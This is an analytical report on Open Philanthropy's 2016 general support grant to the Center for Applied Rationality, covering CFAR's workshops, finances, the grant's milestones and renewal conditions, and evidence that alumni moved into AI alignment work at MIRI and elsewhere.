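# Open Philanthropy's 2016 general support grant to the Center for Applied Rationality

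## CFAR's programs and finances before the grant, 2012 to early 2016

In July 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project recommended a grant of $1,035,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that ran workshops on reasoning and decision-making. The grant provided two years of general support, meaning money for CFAR's work as a whole. *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*, Open Philanthropy's published explanation of the grant, and *Center for Applied Rationality*, the record kept by the funder, Good Ventures, both describe it as one of a small number of 2016 grants to organisations in the effective altruism (EA) community. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good.

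Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, drew most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In early 2016 it was still separating from GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and its team had roughly doubled in a year. In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Holden Karnofsky made risks from advanced AI a major priority and hoped to recommend at least $10 million each for criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and biosecurity. He set no such target for effective altruism, writing only of a "strong possibility" of grants to help the movement grow, which would be a change from the organisation's earlier position. Nick Beckstead, who had strong connections in the movement, was to lead that work, and later investigated the CFAR grant.

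### Origin and teaching

CFAR began among people connected to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that did technical research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. According to Issa Rice and Vipul Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk, and in 2011 Anna Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered to do something about it. The first training camps took place that summer. The legal entity was formed in July 2011 as the Feynman Foundation and took its present name a year later. Salamon was a cofounder and the executive director. Andrew Critch, also a cofounder, became a research fellow at MIRI, and Julia Galef was president until the end of 2016.

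A worry about AI came first, but CFAR described a wider mission to its donors. In *Why CFAR?*, a fundraising post of December 2013, it said its long-term goal was to produce people able and willing to deal with the problems that matter, whichever those proved to be. They would need three qualities: competence, the ability to get things done; epistemic rationality, the ability to form accurate beliefs even when data are scarce or the truth is unwelcome; and "do-gooding", a desire to improve the world together with the habit of starting projects that might.

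The standard workshop lasted four days, and participants lived on site. By 2015 the instructors were covering the individual techniques in the first two days and leaving the last two for practice in combining them. In the weeks after the workshop, participants received emails and had group calls, one-to-one sessions and "accountability buddies".

CFAR taught, for example, a technique called double crux. As CFAR explained it in *Why CFAR? The view from 2015*, two people who disagree look together for an underlying question whose answer could change both their minds, instead of taking turns arguing for their own side as people usually do. One practice problem asked two players to estimate, without the internet, how many barrels of oil the world sold in 1970. Suppose one player's estimate is three times the other's, and she imagines far more cars on the road in 1970 than he does. If either player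 would revise their oil estimate after accepting the other's figure for cars, the number of cars is the crux, and they discuss that instead of oil.

Participants also learned to use the procedure on their own. Someone who is often late and wants to stop can treat the habit as a disagreement between two parts of the mind, perhaps over whether lateness does any harm, and look for what would settle it.

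In the discussion of *Why CFAR's Mission?*, readers asked why CFAR used a four-day format instead of offering weekly classes. Anna Salamon (2016) answered that staff had tried sessions of one hour, three hours and a day. She said participants at multi-day residential events were far more likely to give high scores for being glad they came, and staff thought they absorbed more and talked more honestly. The scores are evidence that people enjoyed the longer events, but they don't show that people learned more. One reader pointed to the case for spaced practice over crash courses. Salamon replied that the format would be a poor way to memorise facts but worked better than anything else CFAR had found for teaching ways of thinking. When another reader asked for examples of real problems that alumni had solved with these skills, Salamon wrote that some alumni were running start-ups or doing research,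 but that for larger problems there was "not much to point to as yet".

### Programs in 2014 and 2015

CFAR ran nine standard workshops in 2014, including its first in Europe, but only four in 2015, three in the Bay Area and one in Boston. Staff chose to run fewer so they would have time to improve the workshops, run other programs and build better internal systems. CFAR put much of its effort that year into the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, a three-week training for prospective alignment researchers.

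Events for alumni of CFAR's programs were a smaller part of its work. CFAR did not charge for them but told participants the cost per person and invited donations. With these donations, two short workshops on applying its methods to AI risk and other hard problems broke even, as did a Boston workshop on identifying the most important problem in one's own life or work. CFAR lost about $2,000 on a session to train volunteer mentors and about $15,000 on the annual reunion, which about 130 people attended. These figures exclude staff time.

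In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, also recommended $111,757 for a CFAR workshop for "45 of the most promising AI students". This workshop was almost certainly separate from the MIRI program, though Rice and Naik wondered whether they were the same, because MIRI paid for its own program and CFAR still listed the Future of Life Institute workshop among its plans for the coming year in December 2015.

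The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) brought high school students of exceptional mathematical ability, many of them high scorers in national or international competitions, to the Bay Area for two weeks. It first ran in 2012. SPARC had no full-time staff of its own, and its main organisers other than Salamon were unpaid. The unpaid organisers included Critch and two AI researchers, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt. CFAR was SPARC's legal sponsor, and Cisco and MIRI covered the costs in 2015.

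In May 2016, two months before the general support grant, Open Philanthropy recommended a $304,000 grant for SPARC, with $137,000 for 2016 and $167,000 for 2017. SPARC's total budget in 2015 had been about $90,000. Open Philanthropy's page on the SPARC grant, *Center for Applied Rationality*, says the money would fund alumni events, travel, contingencies and half the pay of a new logistics manager. CFAR would pay the other half. The grant would also let SPARC keep its corporate donations as its first reserve. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it could hardly assess SPARC's impact, because the program was so young and its participants were still in school. It relied instead on its high opinion of the instructors and the students' evident talent. Its main reservation was that the new manager would report to CFAR.

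### Evidence on the workshops' effects

CFAR tried to find out whether the standard workshop changed people. *2015 Longitudinal Study*, by its research associate Dan Keys, compared participants' answers to a survey shortly before the workshop with their answers about a year later. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey before a workshop between February 2014 and April 2015, 135 (69%) took the second. Their average age at the outset was about 27.

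Keys expressed each change as an effect size, d, which is the average score afterwards minus the average score before, divided by the standard deviation of the scores before. With a d of 0.3, an average participant would move from the 50th to the 62nd percentile of the original group. The table gives some of Keys's results.

| Measure | Effect size (d) | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
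| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | yes |
| Emotions help rather than hinder | 0.41 | yes |
| Satisfaction with work, school or career | 0.36 | yes |
| Rate of acquiring useful techniques | 0.34 | yes |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | yes |
| Reasoning through alternative cases | 0.19 | no |
| Income | 0.05 | no |
| Hours worked | -0.10 | no |

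Thirteen of the 24 measures in the full set improved significantly. Chance alone would be expected to produce one or two such results, so luck is not a good explanation. But the study had no control group, which makes it harder to tell what caused the improvement. To create one, CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to attend and keep them away for a year, which it judged too expensive.

Keys considered other explanations for the reported gains. People who gained little may have been less likely to answer the second survey. If everyone who dropped out had not changed at all, the true effects would be 69% of the reported size. That estimate is probably too low, because follow-up with participants from the last two workshops raised their response rate to 88%, and their average effect was the same as the whole sample's. Ordinary maturing also explains little, since conscientiousness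 rises by about 0.03 a year at this age, compared with 0.24 in the study. It is harder to rule out that people sign up for a workshop when life is going badly and would have recovered anyway. On that point, Keys polled five colleagues, who leaned very slightly towards thinking that participants arrive at a high point.

The reliance on self-reports is the more serious weakness. Workshops taught people that planning for obstacles is wise and that emotions should serve one's goals, so alumni may have learned which answers look good. Keys advised putting less weight on those two results, which are the two largest effects in the table. CFAR was also surveying participants' friends but had not finished collecting the answers.

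The study produced little evidence on whether the workshop improved participants' thinking. To avoid practice effects, half the participants answered each bias question before the workshop and the other half after it, which left the samples too small. On three of the four tests, Keys could not detect the bias in the group at all, let alone a reduction in it. On the fourth, a logic puzzle, 34% answered correctly before the workshop and 43% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study did not focus on the accuracy of participants' beliefs or their impact on the world, so it bears mainly on competence, the first of CFAR's three qualities.

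CFAR had used a control group once, in 2012, when it randomised admission for some applicants and surveyed both groups before the workshops and about a year later. Those who attended showed significant gains on brief measures of emotional stability and of self-efficacy, the belief that one can handle problems. But the study measured many outcomes in a small sample, which, as Keys noted, makes false positives more likely and exaggerates the effects that reach significance. The later study again found gains on both traits (0.13 and 0.16), though these were smaller than its headline results.

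In 2015, CFAR also set out to measure participants' "strategic usefulness" before and after training. Staff built a metric and began tracking it, but found it too unwieldy and socially awkward to use regularly.

### The 2015 accounts and the plans for 2016

In CFAR's year-end post of December 2015, its new managing director, Pete Michaud, claimed a "huge increase in organizational capital". At the start of the year, he wrote, workshops were stressful, and logistics and accounting took up the days between them. Since then, staff had made accounting and venue searches routine, trained volunteers to do follow-up calls, hired Michaud and Duncan Sabien, and split the organisation into Core, for operations, and Labs, for research. These changes were real, but most concerned how CFAR organised its work rather than what the work achieved, and Open Philanthropy was less positive about CFAR's management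 the following year.

CFAR's operating costs averaged about $40,000 a month in 2015 and rose to $44,000 after September, including $30,000 for payroll. That was hardly more than it had spent two years earlier, when five full-time employees each earned $3,500 a month before tax. In the eight months before the post, CFAR had lost at least three people it wanted to hire because it could not pay what they needed.

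The four standard workshops brought in about $123,000 more than they cost, excluding staff time. This was about $107,000 less than in 2014, although the average workshop earned about $6,000 more. MIRI also paid $85,000 for the Summer Fellows Program on top of its costs. Together these would cover about five months of operations. Donations made up a little over half of revenue. Even with the previous winter's fundraiser included, CFAR expected to end December about $30,000 short for the year unless more money came in.

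For 2016, CFAR hoped to add about 1,000 new alumni, close to ten times its existing pace, and thought it might become "largely or maybe even entirely" self-supporting. At the 2015 average of $31,000 a workshop, about 17 standard workshops a year would have covered its costs of $44,000 a month. Adding 1,000 alumni, at 30 or so per workshop, would have taken more than 30 workshops. On paper, that many would have covered its costs with a good deal to spare, but the $31,000 excludes the staff time needed for the extra workshops.

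It also assumes that CFAR could sell the places. CFAR was still looking for a sales manager, and Michaud said the main limit on the plan was recruiting an excellent salesperson or team. Without that, CFAR would grow more slowly through its mentors and alumni. It did grow more slowly. In July 2017 its home page gave a total of 909 workshop alumni, fewer than it had hoped to add in 2016 alone.

CFAR's winter fundraiser ran to the end of January 2016, with supporters adding a dollar for every two that others gave. It went relatively poorly, according to Open Philanthropy, and left CFAR with very small reserves at the start of a year in which it planned to hire a sales team, a community manager and an office assistant.

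## The grant decision of 2016: terms, reasons and reservations

The grant came to $517,500 a year for two years, nearly enough to pay all of CFAR's operating costs, which were running at $44,000 a month, or $528,000 a year, in late 2015. The table shows the approximate budget that Open Philanthropy published, with each purpose's share of the total.

| Purpose | First year | Second year | Total | Share |
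|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational improvements | $360,000 | $360,000 | $720,000 | 70% |
| EuroSPARC 2016 | $120,000 | none | $120,000 | 12% |
| Workshop scholarships | $100,000 | none | $100,000 | 10% |
| Half of one staff post | $47,500 | $47,500 | $95,000 | 9% |
| All purposes | $627,500 | $407,500 | $1,035,000 | 100% (rounded) |

The money for organisational improvements, $30,000 a month, equalled CFAR's entire payroll at the end of 2015. CFAR planned to raise salaries and bring in a variable pay scale, hire an executive assistant and someone dedicated to operations, and pay outside firms for accounting and other services. It also wanted senior staff to spend less time selling workshop places. Open Philanthropy did not publish how much would go to each. The pay rises at least addressed a known problem, since low pay had already prevented CFAR from making several hires.

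CFAR said in its announcement of the grant that the scholarships were for "promising effective altruists and similar folk". It planned workshops that would introduce participants to both effective altruism (EA) and CFAR's own methods. It hoped some would then change their career plans to work on global catastrophic risks, join EA organisations, or pursue ambitious projects as scientists or entrepreneurs.

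The new employee would work half-time on CFAR's operations and half-time on logistics for SPARC. The SPARC grant already covered half of the post, so with this grant Open Philanthropy was funding all of it, at about $95,000 a year.

EuroSPARC was a pilot of a European version of SPARC. It would last eight days, with 10 instructors and about 20 mathematically gifted high school students, who would attend free and could get help with travel costs. The budget was about $6,000 per student. EuroSPARC would cost about $30,000 more than the longer SPARC had in 2015, partly because it, unlike SPARC, would pay instructors for teaching and preparation. The budget also included a margin for unexpected costs, part of which could go to CFAR's general support. The margin was sensible because SPARC had gone 15% over budget in 2015, according to CFAR's accounts for the program, and CFAR had paid the excess.

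### How Open Philanthropy reached the decision

Nick Beckstead was the primary investigator. He was Program Officer for Scientific Research in May 2016, as Open Philanthropy noted when it made the SPARC grant, but he also worked on AI risk and effective altruism. Open Philanthropy had several conversations with Anna Salamon and spoke to other contacts in the EA community, whom it did not name. Its list of sources included CFAR's proposal and 2015 fundraising page but not Keys's longitudinal study, the most careful evidence CFAR had about its workshops.

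*Our Grantmaking So Far*, published in February 2016, describes how Open Philanthropy approved grants. An investigator first collected basic facts, such as how much money the applicant wanted, what it would pay for, who else might provide it and what could go wrong. The investigator then asked colleagues for permission to express "strong interest" to the applicant. Open Philanthropy added this step so that applicants would not spend weeks on a proposal it was unlikely to fund. After the two sides settled the details, both Cari Tuna, the president, and Holden Karnofsky, the executive director, had to approve the grant. How closely they examined it depended on the field, the size of the grant and how far they trusted the investigator.

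The grant was small by Open Philanthropy's standards. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* puts the year's recommended grants at more than $100 million, and the general support grant to CFAR was about 1% of that. It was still twice the $500,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended for MIRI that year.

After Tuna and Karnofsky approved a grant, staff still had to finish due diligence and a grant agreement. In many cases, Open Philanthropy then sent its recommendation to a donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose host organisation has the final say over payments. Open Philanthropy added grants to its public database only once they were complete, and Karnofsky acknowledged that announcements often came months after recommendations.

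CFAR had already run EuroSPARC when the grant became public, and told its supporters that it had paid for the program from the first portion of the money. Open Philanthropy thought EuroSPARC was unlikely to go ahead that summer without the grant, so CFAR could not have waited for the paperwork.

Beckstead did not write the public explanation. Program officers had once written a single document that both recommended a grant internally and explained it to the public. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) said that other staff now produced the public versions, which gave program officers more time for their main work, and that Open Philanthropy would no longer write in detail about every grant. Open Philanthropy made a partial exception for CFAR because many of its own supporters knew the organisation.

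The published reasons are a colleague's summary of Beckstead's case, and CFAR staff reviewed the summary before it appeared. In a note on its policy, Open Philanthropy said that it might write little about a grant if, for example, the grantee was uncomfortable. The published criticism is therefore unlikely to be harsher than Open Philanthropy's private view.

### The reservation and the reasons

On the page announcing the million-dollar grant, Open Philanthropy judged CFAR's management and operations to be "below the standards that we normally expect from our grantees". It saw only limited improvement over the previous two years, with the possible exception of the MIRI Summer Fellows Program in 2015. The same concern had been its main reservation about the SPARC grant in May.

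Open Philanthropy gave no examples of bad management, but CFAR's promises suggest what some of the problems were. In *Metrics and Milestones*, the published part of its proposal, CFAR promised to make it possible to find out quickly how much it had raised and how fast it was spending, and to make clear to its staff what each of them was responsible for. When the grant became public, CFAR was calling its accounting and financial reporting systems "kluge-y" and planning to replace them, despite the progress on accounting that Michaud had reported in December 2015.

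Open Philanthropy supported CFAR anyway, mainly because its workshops introduced people to the EA community or strengthened their ties to it. Improving people's reasoning was a secondary interest. Open Philanthropy thought CFAR broadly shared its values and goals and had already had some success in drawing talented people into work on causes such as AI risk, and it wanted this to continue and grow. However, it worried that CFAR might attract mainly people without a background in AI.

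Open Philanthropy also made the grant because CFAR was short of funds and believed that more money would let it deal with its organisational weaknesses. Open Philanthropy thought other donors were unlikely to pay for changes on this scale. It hoped the grant would make CFAR more professional and able to do the same work better.

This reasoning fits one of the kinds of grant that Open Philanthropy had said it found most compelling, in which the applicant stood out as "especially competent and/or aligned with our values" and had a reasonable idea but too little money. CFAR qualified on values and lack of money but not on competence, and the "and/or" meant that it did not need both competence and aligned values. Open Philanthropy had also said that it would rely on informed judgement rather than require a strong track record or a demonstrable evidence base.

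### Whether money could fix the management

Giving a badly run organisation money to improve its management makes sense if lack of money is a large part of the problem. If CFAR's accounts were poor because its executives had to spend their time selling workshop places to meet the payroll, a grant would free them to improve the accounts. CFAR described a similar situation, writing that without a grant it would concentrate on running more workshops and its executives would spend much of their time on sales.

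The accounts might also have been poor because the managers gave them too little priority or were not good at organising people. In that case the grant would give more money to the managers whose work Open Philanthropy doubted. CFAR partly conceded this when it wrote, "We suspect we should have done some of this work before." The limited improvement over two years could support either explanation, because CFAR was short of money throughout.

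Some of the planned spending could help even if CFAR's managers were weak, since an outside accountant can produce proper accounts for a client who is bad at accounting, and an assistant can take over administrative work. But someone at CFAR still had to choose the accountant, decide who was responsible for what and notice when a new hire was failing. Open Philanthropy's published terms did not include a change of leadership, but Michaud replaced Salamon as executive director at the end of 2016, according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*.

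Research on other nonprofits gives some evidence that outside help can strengthen an organisation. The Administration for Children and Families, in *Research Brief—Building Non-Profit Capacity* (2010), described an evaluation that randomly assigned organisations to a US government program of capacity-building services or to a control group. Organisations in the program improved significantly more in all five areas examined. Random assignment makes this good evidence that the help caused the improvement. However, the program provided services to social and health service organisations, whereas CFAR received cash and had to arrange most of the improvements itself. The result also doesn't show whether the organisations' clients were better off.

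NC State's *For Nonprofits, Even Non-Finance ‘Capacity Grants’ Stimulate Financial Growth* summarised a later study by Amanda Stewart and Lewis Faulk of more than 400 nonprofits that had applied to one large foundation. The 184 that received capacity-building grants grew financially by about 10% over the next three years. Grants for improving finances and fundraising did no better than those for other kinds of improvement. Stewart suggested that a capacity grant might work partly as a seal of approval that attracts other donors. If so, CFAR could have benefited from Open Philanthropy's name however it spent the money, although Open Philanthropy had also publicly criticised its management. The foundation in the study chose which applicants to fund, so it may have picked nonprofits that were going to grow anyway.

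The Overdeck Family Foundation's experience with capacity-building projects gives more reason for caution. Lucy Brainard wrote in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* that the foundation had supported more than 200 of them since 2020. Some that grantees rated highly at the end had produced no lasting change in their organisations six to 12 months later. Brainard also noted that these projects take up staff time and leaders' attention even when a funder pays for them.

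The time CFAR spent on the repairs would come partly out of its workshops, which were what Open Philanthropy valued. CFAR could have expanded the workshop program instead, so the grant was in this respect a bet that a better-run CFAR would later make up for slower growth in 2016 and 2017. One argument for the bet was that a CFAR that depended on selling workshop places would have had to favour people who could pay, who were not necessarily the people Open Philanthropy hoped to see in AI safety or at EA organisations. But Open Philanthropy did not publish an estimate comparing the two options.

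Open Philanthropy's point about other donors also leaves open whether the repairs were worth $720,000. If nobody else would pay for them, the grant was more likely to affect whether they happened, but that doesn't establish their value. Open Philanthropy took the disappointing winter fundraiser as a sign that CFAR was underfunded, but donors who knew CFAR may have held back because they shared the doubts about its management.

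### The milestones in CFAR's proposal

The proposal set six milestones. CFAR consulted staff at MIRI in choosing them, because MIRI had recently improved its own administration.

| Deadline | Milestone | What CFAR would have in place |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Financial reports | Quick answers on income, spending and burn rate, no more than a month out of date |
| 6 months | Metrics | Measures of its effect on participants, its reputation and its efficiency, already in use to guide programs |
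| 6 months | Donor stewardship | Regular newsletters, financial reports and public reviews; a clean donor database; automatic receipts; occasional events |
| 12 months | Staff management | A shared understanding of each employee's role and responsibilities |
| 12 months | Published metrics | A public account of the measures, the reasons for them and CFAR's targets |
| 12 months | Customer management | Less staff time per participant; automated name badges, schedules and workbooks; a participant database |

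The metrics mattered most to the grant's purpose. CFAR proposed to track participants' satisfaction with workshops, both soon afterwards and in the long term, and changes in their personal effectiveness. It would also record plan changes, meaning significant changes participants made to their careers or giving after a workshop, as one measure of how it affected their attempts to do good. To measure its efficiency, it would count the staff hours needed to put on a workshop.

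CFAR expected to reach 80% of the milestones with the grant and about 15% without it. If the six milestones are counted equally, that is about five with the grant and one without. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that the grant would have a large effect, and that CFAR would make almost none of the repairs on time without it.

The estimate is weak evidence because it came from the applicant, and a wide gap between the two figures made the grant look more useful. CFAR did not show how it had arrived at either figure. It had also "calibrated" the milestones so that it would aim for all of them and expect to miss a few, so the 80% partly reflects how difficult CFAR chose to make them.

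CFAR's 15% forecast depended heavily on what it would choose to do. CFAR explained that the milestones would not have been "immediate priorities" without a grant because it would have been busy raising revenue from workshops. Some of the work, such as writing a regular newsletter or agreeing on who does what, was cheap, and a determined management might have done it on a tight budget. The forecast also covered only the six- and 12-month deadlines, so the grant may have brought forward some improvements that CFAR would have made later anyway.

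In its 2018 renewal, Open Philanthropy found that CFAR had "largely met its milestones", which is consistent with the 80% forecast. The other forecast could not be tested, because nobody could observe what CFAR would have done without the money. Even if both were accurate, they would show only the grant's effect on CFAR's administration, not how many more people went into AI safety or other valuable work because CFAR had better accounts.

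### The conditions for renewal

Open Philanthropy planned to look at CFAR's progress at the end of the first year, with $407,500 of the grant budgeted for the second. It hoped that by then CFAR would be substantially more effective, and that there would be alumni doing highly impactful work who gave CFAR some of the credit for their decisions, planning or success.

Open Philanthropy singled out several of CFAR's promises to consider when deciding on renewal. CFAR had promised to publish measures of its impact, especially significant plan changes among alumni, and to improve its accounts and financial reports. It would send quarterly updates to supporters and quarterly financial reports to its board, and put annual reviews and plans on its website. It would also raise money more effectively by keeping a better donor database and closer relationships with its main donors. If CFAR improved in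 these ways, Open Philanthropy was likely to renew the grant for additional years and would consider helping it expand.

Most of these conditions were easy to check, but meeting them would show little about whether CFAR was influencing people's careers. CFAR had to publish its plan changes, but Open Philanthropy set no minimum number. Open Philanthropy also did not mention the milestone on staff roles, which was closest to its complaint about management, though its list was not meant to be complete.

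Open Philanthropy planned to ask in its follow-up how many plan changes there had been and which were the most significant. It would also consider how impressive the scholarship recipients were and whether they would have come to a workshop without the money. For EuroSPARC, it would ask whether the program had attracted good students, whether they had enjoyed it, and whether SPARC's instructors thought it had gone well.

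CFAR could also win a renewal without meeting the milestones. Open Philanthropy said it might continue its support if CFAR had "other unanticipated achievements that we see as highly impactful". The clause made sense for a funder that cared more about people's careers than about donor databases. If one workshop led an excellent researcher into AI alignment, late financial reports would be a poor reason to stop funding CFAR. But Open Philanthropy did not define a highly impactful achievement, so it could renew the grant for almost any success it found persuasive. The clause also weakened the pressure on CFAR to make the improvements that took up most of the budget.

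## The evidence that workshops led people into AI alignment work, 2015 to 2017

Open Philanthropy gave three examples of CFAR's influence when it explained the grant: the founding of the Future of Life Institute, MIRI's recruitment of researchers, and the success of Wave, a start-up that reduces the fees people pay to send money abroad. It said these cases "plausibly demonstrate" that the workshops could lead people to do more valuable work.

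Wave has nothing to do with AI. Open Philanthropy relied on the word of Wave's founder, who described CFAR as influential in the company's success. Open Philanthropy did not report what the founder had learned from CFAR or how Wave might have fared without it.

For evidence of CFAR's role in the founding of the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy relied on conversations with CFAR and comments by Max Tegmark, one of the institute's five founders. Tegmark called CFAR "instrumental in the birth" of the institute. CFAR (2017) gave a longer account in a set of case studies of alumni working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future).

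Four of the founders were CFAR alumni. Victoria Krakovna had given little thought to AI safety before she attended one of the first training camps in 2011. There she met members of Boston's "rationality community", people interested in better reasoning, and she joined them when she moved to the city for her PhD. Tegmark, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn attended a workshop in March 2013 and got to know the Boston group that autumn. Some of the volunteers who helped launch the institute in 2014 and plan its January 2015 AI safety conference came from this group, and others came from universities and EA groups. The conference led Elon Musk to donate $10 million for AI safety research, and Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million.

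Some of this would probably have happened anyway. Tallinn, Tegmark and the fifth founder, Anthony Aguirre, had worked together on a conference in 2011, and by 2013 they wanted to do more about existential risk. Krakovna guessed that without the rationality community the institute would probably not have taken the form it did, and that there might have been no 2015 conference. But she thought some of the founders would most likely have started a similar project. CFAR seems to have contributed mainly by connecting the founders with each other and with volunteers. Tegmark was also a supporter of CFAR, since his institute had recommended a grant to it in 2015.

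### MIRI's recruits and what they were worth

The MIRI example was the 2015 Summer Fellows Program, which Open Philanthropy understood to have been "relatively successful" at recruiting staff. Open Philanthropy did not name its source. In CFAR's year-end post for 2015, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, called the program "a resounding success". He said that many participants had gained skills relevant to alignment research and that several had joined MIRI as a direct result.

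One participant disputed this in the comments. This person was not sure that anyone had gained new skills, and thought new ideas, persuasion and social connections were enough to explain the hires. Soares replied that he did not claim the program had developed skill in even the median participant, but that it had greatly affected a few people and led to at least one hire that would not otherwise have happened. He considered turning one very talented person into an alignment researcher within three weeks enough for a resounding success. Another reader found this definition of success peculiar, since CFAR could hardly use it to advertise a workshop.

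Soares's standard is reasonable for a funder that mainly wants more researchers. But if the participant was right about why people joined, the hires are weak evidence that CFAR's techniques improve anyone's thinking. A three-week stay with MIRI's researchers might have worked as well without the techniques.

The value of the hires also depends on the value of MIRI's research. When Open Philanthropy decided to fund CFAR, it guessed that helping MIRI recruit "might be quite valuable". It then finished an evaluation of MIRI and substantially lowered that estimate before publishing its reasons for the grant, though it remained quite unsure.

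For the evaluation, MIRI chose five of its best papers and results from the previous 18 months. Four of the five were about assigning sensible probabilities to logical statements that would take too much computation to check. Open Philanthropy had two of its four technical advisers review each of the four written papers, and also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The fifth result, on "logical induction", had not yet been written up, so only Paul Christiano, one of the advisers, and Daniel Dewey, a program officer, reviewed it. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

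Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on its main agenda and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research it might fund. The advisers thought the work especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. The total output reviewed was about what they would expect from an intelligent graduate student working without supervision for one to three years. One paper was an exception, and its reviewer found it technically impressive.

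There are reasons to doubt the verdict. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, reviewers would be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, was the most optimistic.

Still, the evaluation was closely relevant to CFAR's claims. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection of papers weighted towards newer staff, to judge what another hire would add. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Scott Garrabrant were among the authors, and CFAR later presented all three as people it had helped bring to MIRI.

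Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, and recommended $500,000 instead. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the grant to August 2016, a month after the CFAR grant. It was still the largest grant MIRI had received, according to MIRI (2016). Open Philanthropy supported MIRI partly because it thought MIRI might increase the supply of technical people interested in AI risk. In 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support at $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the earlier annual rate.

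Open Philanthropy also feared that most of CFAR's recruits had no background in AI or machine learning, and it was "highly uncertain" how much they would add if so. The case studies partly support this concern. Garrabrant was a graduate student in mathematics, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a research associate who attended the same summer program, was studying logic. Taylor, however, had planned to do machine learning research at Google.

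### The researchers' own estimates

In its case studies, CFAR asked alumni to guess what they would have done without it. Three MIRI researchers gave answers specific enough for a rough calculation.

Taylor, who later criticised both organisations, attended a workshop in January 2015 and spent much of it thinking about her career. She thought she would probably have joined MIRI anyway, but later, and put the chance that she would never have joined at 10% to 50%. Patrick LaVictoire attended in 2012 and joined MIRI in 2015. He guessed that CFAR's existence had raised his chance of working at MIRI from about 30% to about 60%. Garrabrant had already made progress on some of MIRI's problems before the 2015 summer program. He thought he would most likely have joined half a year later, but might have taken a postdoctoral position instead.

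The following calculation is only an illustration. Taylor's figure needs no adjustment because it concerns someone who did join, but LaVictoire's does. If he had a 60% chance of joining with CFAR and a 30% chance without it, he would have joined anyway in half of the cases in which he joined, so the chance that CFAR made the difference is about 50%. This assumes that CFAR never discouraged him from joining. Garrabrant gave no probability for the postdoctoral position, so the table assumes 20%.

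| Researcher | Chance of not joining MIRI without CFAR | Expected additional researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Jessica Taylor | 10% to 50% | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Patrick LaVictoire | about 50% | 0.5 |
| Scott Garrabrant | 20% (assumed) | 0.2 |
| All three | | 0.8 to 1.2 |

On these figures, the three hires amount to about one additional researcher, plus the time gained because Taylor and Garrabrant joined sooner. Soares's account of MIRI's hiring supports this way of counting. He believed that MIRI was short of suitable people from 2013 to 2016, so if one of its researchers had not joined, it would most likely have had a smaller team instead of hiring someone else.

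The total leaves out other effects. Soares estimated that 5% to 10% of MIRI's research output came from personal effectiveness its staff had gained from CFAR. With six research fellows, that would equal the work of 0.3 to 0.6 of a researcher.

The count also leaves out Fallenstein, for whom CFAR gave no probability. She had collaborated with MIRI before her workshop in July 2013, but felt unable to leave her PhD program for a full-time job there. Shortly after the workshop, a conversation with a CFAR staff member helped her work out why, and she then made plans to join. Soares credited her with his arrival at MIRI in 2014, and thought he would otherwise have arrived at least a couple of years later. If he is right, her hiring had a much larger effect than the count suggests.

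All these figures are guesses, some made years after the workshop, about what would have happened otherwise. LaVictoire said he did not expect to be especially well calibrated on such questions. CFAR also chose whom to feature, so these cases aren't a representative sample of its alumni.

### The 2017 impact study

CFAR tried to survey all its alumni in May 2016, and again with an expanded survey in June 2017. Staff read each person's answers and credited them with an "increase in expected impact" if they judged that the person's current path was high-impact and substantially better than their old one, and that CFAR had played a significant role in the change. Future work could count if the person was taking concrete steps towards it. Donors generally had to have given effective charities $5,000 more than they would have without CFAR, or to plan to give 5% of their income.

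Of its 894 alumni, CFAR counted 159, or 18%. It put each of them in one category.

| Main type of work | Alumni |
|---|---|
| Donations to EA organisations or causes | 32 |
| Steps towards a technical AI safety career, with no job or track record yet | 28 |
| Other EA careers | 27 |
| EA or AI organisations other than MIRI and CFAR | 19 |
| Leading or helping with local groups and events | 17 |
| Working at or with MIRI | 15 |
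| Working with CFAR or its high school programs | 13 |
| Other | 8 |

Far fewer than 159 people were working on AI safety. The clearest cases are the 15 who had worked at or with MIRI. Some of the 19 at other organisations also count, since that category included the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI, but it also included GiveWell and other organisations with different aims. The 28 on a technical career path might never find work in the field. CFAR also counted 13 people for working on its own programs, though the study was partly meant to establish the value of those programs.

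About half the alumni did not answer the survey, and CFAR had too little information to classify about a quarter of those who did. It counted nearly all these people as showing no increase, so 159 may be too low. If the people who did not answer resembled those who did, the share would be about 36% instead of 18%. But people whose careers CFAR had changed were probably more likely to reply, so a share closer to 18% is more plausible.

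CFAR also rated the size of each person's increase from 0.1 to 10. By this measure, participants in programs focused on AI gained about 3.3 times as much as participants in standard workshops. That figure is the average of 3.7, the ratio when CFAR gave full credit for a person's increase to every program they had attended, and 2.9, the ratio when it credited only the first program.

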